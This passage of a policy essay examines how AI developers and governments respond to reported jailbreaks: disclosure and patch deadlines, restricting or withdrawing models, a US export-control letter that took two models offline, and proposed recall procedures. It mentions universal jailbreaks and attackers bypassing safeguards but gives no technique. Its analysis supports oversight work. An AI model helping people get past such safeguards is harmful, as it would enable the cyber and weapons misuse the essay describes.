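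From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to repair vulnerabilities. The Act sets no fixed deadline for patches but requires them "without delay" (Garberding, 2026). If regulators decide that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, this could become Europe's clearest legal duty to fix them.

China already requires more than notice. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. The rule mainly covers what a chatbot tells the public, so it isn't designed for a researcher's report of a dangerous capability.

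### A jailbreak reported at 9:00 on a Monday

Suppose a researcher reports a universal cyber jailbreak to an American developer at 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026. The company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, follows the EU code, sells a desktop app in Europe and has made the same pledges as Anthropic.

At first nobody misuses the jailbreak. The company has no deadline for replying to the report, though it would reply by Thursday if it treated the report like one about a software flaw. It reproduces the jailbreak on Tuesday afternoon and puts it in the most severe class, so it must start work on a temporary block immediately. It would still have kept its pledge if it had taken two weeks to confirm the severity. It must also tell US officials quickly.

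California law requires nothing of the developer, and the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline doesn't apply. Under the EU code, the developer decides that the jailbreak has undermined its safety case and approves an updated report on Monday 14 December. It must give the AI Office access to the report by 21 December. The fix still has no deadline. If the researcher follows the 90-day custom, the embargo ends on 7 March 2027. For an evaluator covered by the EU code, 30 business days would end around 18 January, or slightly later because of public holidays.

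Now suppose that on Wednesday, while the company is still working out how serious the jailbreak is, a criminal uses the same technique to break into a European hospital's computers. By noon the company knows its model was involved.

- **Cyber Resilience Act:** If the Act covers the jailbreak, an early warning is due by noon on Thursday and a fuller notification by noon on Saturday. A final report follows once a remedy is available.
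- **EU code:** The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach by Monday 14 December. If the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's work, the report is due on Friday 11 December.
- **SB 53:** The company may have nothing to report, because an attack on one hospital probably falls short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and a person was directing the model. If the attack did qualify, the report would be due by 24 December, but the company would have to warn an appropriate authority by noon on Thursday if patients' lives were in imminent danger.
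- **RAISE Act:** The law is not yet in force. After 1 January, a qualifying attack would have to be reported within 72 hours.

The company also has to begin mitigation, since it can hardly deny any longer that the jailbreak is severe. Even at this stage, no rule sets a deadline for the fix. The EU code puts some pressure on the company by requiring it to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved". Resolving it requires corrective measures to deal with the harm and reduce the risk, so a company that does nothing must keep sending updates. After the incident is resolved, the company has 60 days to file a final report.

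A company might worry that the hospital's patients will use these reports to sue it. The code's preamble says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice.

### Fixed deadlines or deadlines by severity

A fixed deadline is easy to check. If a company promised to fix every jailbreak within 30 days, it couldn't gain time by rating one as less severe, and a finder would know when to complain.

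The easiest way to meet a 30-day deadline is to block only the reported wording. If a jailbreak counted as fixed once the original prompt failed, the deadline would encourage developers to make the weakest repair. It would also make engineers spend time on trivial jailbreaks because their 30 days were nearly up.

Rushing can also make reports to authorities less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines assume the company has already found the cause. This concern is sound, although the Forum's members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them. The EU code largely addresses the problem by leaving the analysis of causes out of the first report and letting companies record what they don't yet know.

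The Forum also wants lower-risk events and near misses to be reported voluntarily, because too many compulsory reports could hide the serious ones. Other developers may learn of a problem sooner through its members' information-sharing agreement than from a regulator, but the agreement doesn't let the public see whether anyone acted. The Forum points out that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them.

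Setting deadlines by severity directs effort to the most serious jailbreaks. CNAS calls for "a stronger, swifter response" to higher risks, but doesn't propose specific deadlines. But nobody knows which deadline applies until someone has graded the jailbreak's severity, and a company can delay or dispute the grade. In June, Anthropic and the administration would have arrived at different deadlines under such a rule.

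The best arrangement would probably combine the two. Replying to the finder and provisionally grading the jailbreak's severity take staff time but don't require a new classifier, so a company could promise to do both within a few days of every credible report. That would close the gap in Anthropic's pledge. The deadline for mitigation could depend on the grade, from hours for a critical jailbreak to weeks for a minor one.

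A company could commit to a date for retesting its permanent fix against variants of the jailbreak that it hadn't used in training, and explain publicly if the fix failed. It could reasonably take longer if a temporary block is working in the meantime. But the block should also have an end date, because it usually stops legitimate work, and a company that can leave it in place indefinitely has less reason to build something better.

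## Restricting or withdrawing a model

A developer that can't fix a serious jailbreak quickly can still limit what the model does or who can use it in the meantime. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published almost three years before the Fable 5 shutdown, sorts such measures into five groups: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. The list is for hosted models, because a developer can't impose these measures on copies that people have downloaded.

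### Steps short of a shutdown

| Step | What it protects against | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature, such as web browsing or running code | Misuse that depends on that feature | Customers whose products use it |
| Cap the number of requests | Attacks that take many exchanges | Heavy users, including security teams checking large amounts of code |
| Pause new sign-ups | Banned attackers coming back under new names | New customers, including organisations that need help after an attack |
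| Fall back to an older model | Harm that only the newer model makes possible | Anyone whose work is too hard for the older model |
| Limit access to vetted users | Misuse by the general public | Small organisations and foreign users, who may not qualify |
| Withdraw the model | All misuse through the developer and its hosts | Everyone who uses it |

The right step depends on how the jailbreak does harm. A cap on requests can slow an attacker who needs hundreds of exchanges to break into a network, but it doesn't stop a single answer from completing a recipe for a biological weapon. To block such an answer, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the output. A pause on sign-ups makes bans more effective, but it doesn't stop anyone who already has an account and hasn't been caught.

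In one hypothetical case, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and users build agents that run a destabilisation campaign against a small country and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It can make this exception only because it listed those customers in advance. A developer that starts looking for its safety-critical customers during an emergency will probably miss some.

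Vetted access can fail too. In a second hypothetical case, attackers use a leaked model to write jailbreaks faster than a company can block them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

Withdrawal is hardest on businesses that have built the model into their products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises clients that a company may be using a model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool. Switching models can require repeating tests and checking promises made to customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths. They recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with these customers beforehand and that their contracts give developers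 the right to restrict a model.

Two earlier withdrawals were easier because few people depended on the systems yet. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output was toxic, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Like Galactica, Fable 5 had been out for only three days, but businesses had adopted it much faster.

Most of these steps hurt defenders, as stricter classifiers do. After the June shutdown, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that security experts feared AI companies would remove abilities defenders already rely on, to avoid being punished for them. By then, nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the controls.

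### Who can make a developer withdraw a model

The developer usually decides whether to restrict or withdraw a model, as it does under OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same weakness, so O'Brien and colleagues think regulation or industry standards may have to make up for the lost business.

A cloud host can stop offering a model, but that doesn't affect access through the developer's own website or other clouds. It is not publicly known whether any host's contract lets it demand more. To suspend a model, the developer also needs its hosts to cooperate. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether a provider could keep sending requests to a suspended model, which would defeat the purpose of suspending it.

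Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request, where necessary and appropriate, that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act uses "withdrawal" to mean stopping further supply and "recall" to mean getting back or disabling what customers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by switching it off, while the provider of an open-weight model can withdraw it but not recall it.

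Although this is called a "request", the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding. It must also give the company the exact grounds for a measure and normally at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip the response period if the matter is urgent. The Commission could not have used these powers against Fable 5 in June, because they only took effect in August.

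American law had no equivalent, so officials used export controls.

### How the export control letter worked

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, can use one to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China.

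According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

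The letter is lawful only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Export law covers intangible technology, and it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A model's weights fit this description fairly well, but Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights.

BIS has long held that this kind of remote access is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

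The government could reply that access to a model can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, the chance of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model one either.

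Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a regulated item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of the weights, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers or items.

The letter's scope is also hard to reconcile with its second legal ground. That regulation covers military intelligence users in listed countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. Mayer Brown thinks the public evidence gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

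Before the text was public, Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with the text available, called it "novel and uncertain". The letter's legal basis was probably strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff who handle the weights. Rozenshtein points out that some of those people might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

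Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans, but it couldn't tell which users were American. A user's internet connection shows their rough location but not their citizenship. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, an association for technology auditors, says there is no simple way to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality without knowing who each of them is.

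Even a full identity check of Anthropic's own customers would have missed some users. An American bank, for example, might have 500 programmers who reach Fable 5 through one shared connection, which Anthropic sees as a single American customer. If 20 of the programmers are foreign nationals without permanent residence in the US, each of their requests could break the rule, and only the bank knows who they are. With criminal penalties possible and no grace period to build such checks, switching off both models was the safe way to comply.

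A rule based on location would have been easier to carry out, and a list of approved customers would have been easier still. The government used such a list when it allowed Mythos 5 back.

### What review was open

Anthropic could have applied for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through that kind of review, according to S&P Global (2026). An application to restore access would therefore normally have received more scrutiny than the decision to remove it.

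Kessler also told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. The government has not published any such evaluation. If CAISI's researchers considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic reports, it would be useful to know what they told BIS before 12 June.

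The order was difficult to challenge in court because export control decisions are exempt from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger mostly has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no statute gave the department this authority, and that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of such economic importance. It also said that losing the model was threatening its survival.

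No judge ruled on any of this, so the next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### Requests and orders

Before Lutnick sent his letter, officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. A company can refuse a request without breaking the law. An order has to identify a legal authority, carries penalties, and can be challenged in court. Requests are quicker and can be gentler, but officials don't have to give reasons for them, and if the company agrees, a court has nothing to review.

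On 26 June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reported. OpenAI released the models to the public in July. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, so the main drawback was a delay of a few weeks.

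It's unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's two best models offline. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary arrangement backed by that kind of warning is close to an order, but it lacks the written grounds that an order requires.

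In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Mostly they just asked for the images, so the problem was missing safeguards more than a jailbreak. India's technology ministry wrote to X on 2 January and demanded a report on its response within 72 hours. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users.

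X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, who were easier to identify but could still use the feature. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok altogether, on 10 and 11 January, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February but warned that it could block Grok again.

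The regulators dealing with Grok had an easier task in some ways. The harm was already happening in public, so they didn't need a secret report to establish it. They could also tell X which behaviour had to stop. Most of them first gave X a short deadline to explain itself, and X could respond by restricting one feature. But the deadlines alone didn't produce the wider restriction, which X announced only after two countries had blocked the chatbot and Ofcom had begun an investigation that could end in a large fine.

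### Whether a credible report is enough

The best argument for withdrawing a model early is that a jailbreak may cause harm before it is fixed. Unlike a withdrawal, the release of a working exploit or instructions for a weapon cannot be undone. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, in which officials stop exports first and "adjudicate the technical merits later".

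The strength of this argument depends on the cost of a shutdown and the damage it could prevent. Suppose a shutdown costs a model's users $20 million a day, and the jailbreak could enable an attack that does $10 billion in damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if each day offline lowers the chance of that attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, since $20 million is 0.2% of $10 billion. If the worst likely attack would do $50 million in damage, each day offline would have to lower the chance by more than 40 points. A shutdown could easily meet the 0.2-point threshold after a credible report of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, but would almost never meet the 40-point threshold after a report of routine bug-finding.

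A shutdown should be judged by how much it reduces the risk. If attackers can get the same help from another model, it reduces the risk very little, and defenders who have lost the better tool may stop fewer attacks. Anthropic also had another way to learn about the danger in June. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and the model was three days old, so the company should have been able to search all the data since launch for other people using Amazon's technique. Such a search can show whether attackers are already using the technique, though it can't rule out future misuse.

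Suspending a model first is reasonable only if someone judges the merits later. In June the models came back through negotiation, and the government never published a finding on the jailbreak. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, asked who gets to shut down models and on what evidence, and criticized officials for choosing the "least answerable instrument" they had.

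Anthropic's main counterargument was that every model has jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would stop all new releases. This works against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, and even against a rule limited to universal jailbreaks, because UK AISI found those in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch. But it doesn't work against a rule that also requires severe extra harm and a developer that can't contain the problem in time, because far fewer jailbreaks would qualify.

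Some people would welcome a halt to new releases because they think the models are too dangerous. That is a serious position, and it is a reason to license all frontier models openly, but not to single out whichever company most recently had a jailbreak reported to the Treasury.

A low threshold would also discourage reporting. Maldonado warns in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that companies may share less about their weaknesses if the result is a recall. Amazon's report led to the loss of a product Amazon was selling. Another host might report a jailbreak only to the developer, or not report it at all.

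### Proposals for a recall procedure

By late November 2026, several emergency shutdown powers had been proposed in the United States, but none had become law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Another, Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA. Lieu wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before the end of the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

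| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows an order | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already occurred | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate |
| Chance to respond first | Yes, with time to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | None required | Normally at least ten working days |
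| How long it lasts | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable on a new finding | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| How to challenge it | A fast hearing where the government must justify the order, then the courts | A petition within 48 hours, then an appeals court | The EU courts |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Lieu's bill would do little about a jailbreak found before it causes an incident. The emergency power applies only after an incident, and incidents in structured tests don't count. If a researcher showed that a model would help anyone make a biological weapon, the secretary would have to wait for an incident outside testing before using the power. The bill does ask the secretary to consider requiring companies to have a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", much like O'Brien and colleagues' list,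 for cases where there is a credible risk. Companies would then have to be able to restrict a model in stages, but the government still couldn't force them to do so before an incident.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is better suited to jailbreaks because it allows an order before anyone is hurt. But its threshold for casualties and damage is about as high as in California's SB 53, and help with a weapon counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's finding would have fallen far short of these requirements. The act would also require licensed outside assessors to check the largest developers continuously and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. Officials would then have a technical opinion from someone other than the developer or its business partner.

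Under the bill, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have prevented the June letter, because Lutnick cited a different risk, that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could cite the same risk and avoid the hearing, the time limits and the written finding. Congress would have to close that gap explicitly if it wanted the new procedure to replace letters like Lutnick's.

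In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters' reporting on the bill, but the bill's text had not been published.

### What a fair procedure needs

The developer should get the evidence in writing, because its engineers can't test a claim without the technique, the model's answers and an explanation of why officials think those answers are dangerous. The government can require them to keep this confidential, just as software companies keep flaws secret until they are fixed. In June, Anthropic had to infer the government's concern from a report it had seen.

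There should also be a published severity threshold for restricting or withdrawing a model, with milder measures below it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes four levels of response. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring. A jailbreak that gives attackers moderate extra help would lead to narrower access and more logging. If people can bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the model would be temporarily restricted. An emergency order would be used only for an acute threat to national security. Under this scheme, Amazon's finding would probably have led to a patch.

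Maldonado would also require the government to show that the capability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models. This is a good test as long as officials compare how reliably each model performs. A free model that finds the same bug in one attempt out of 50 is not equivalent to one that finds it every time.

The developer needs a chance to reply and to fix the problem before officials escalate. Maldonado suggests modeling the process on software vulnerability disclosure, with a set period for a patch and stronger measures only if the patch fails. For a severe jailbreak, that period might be only hours, and the developer could be asked to switch off the affected capability in the meantime. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. He argues that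 72 hours is enough to check one specific claim about a model the government has already tested.

That requires enough staff. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Two serious reports in the same week could overwhelm CAISI. A government that can't check claims will be tempted to believe them all or ignore them all.

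Finally, the order should state the conditions for lifting it. The FRONTIER Act requires this and would oblige the secretary to lift an order once the company had met the conditions or the risk had passed. Engineers should be able to test whether the conditions have been met. For example, an order could require that the reported technique and 200 unseen variants succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. A company could work towards that target, and an outside tester could confirm the result. Requiring safeguards that no one can ever bypass would keep any model offline permanently.

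Developers should also rehearse restricting and withdrawing their models. Bureau of AI asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures that these proposals depend on. A developer that has practised switching off one feature, or moving hospitals to an older model, can offer officials better options than leaving the model running or shutting it down for everyone.
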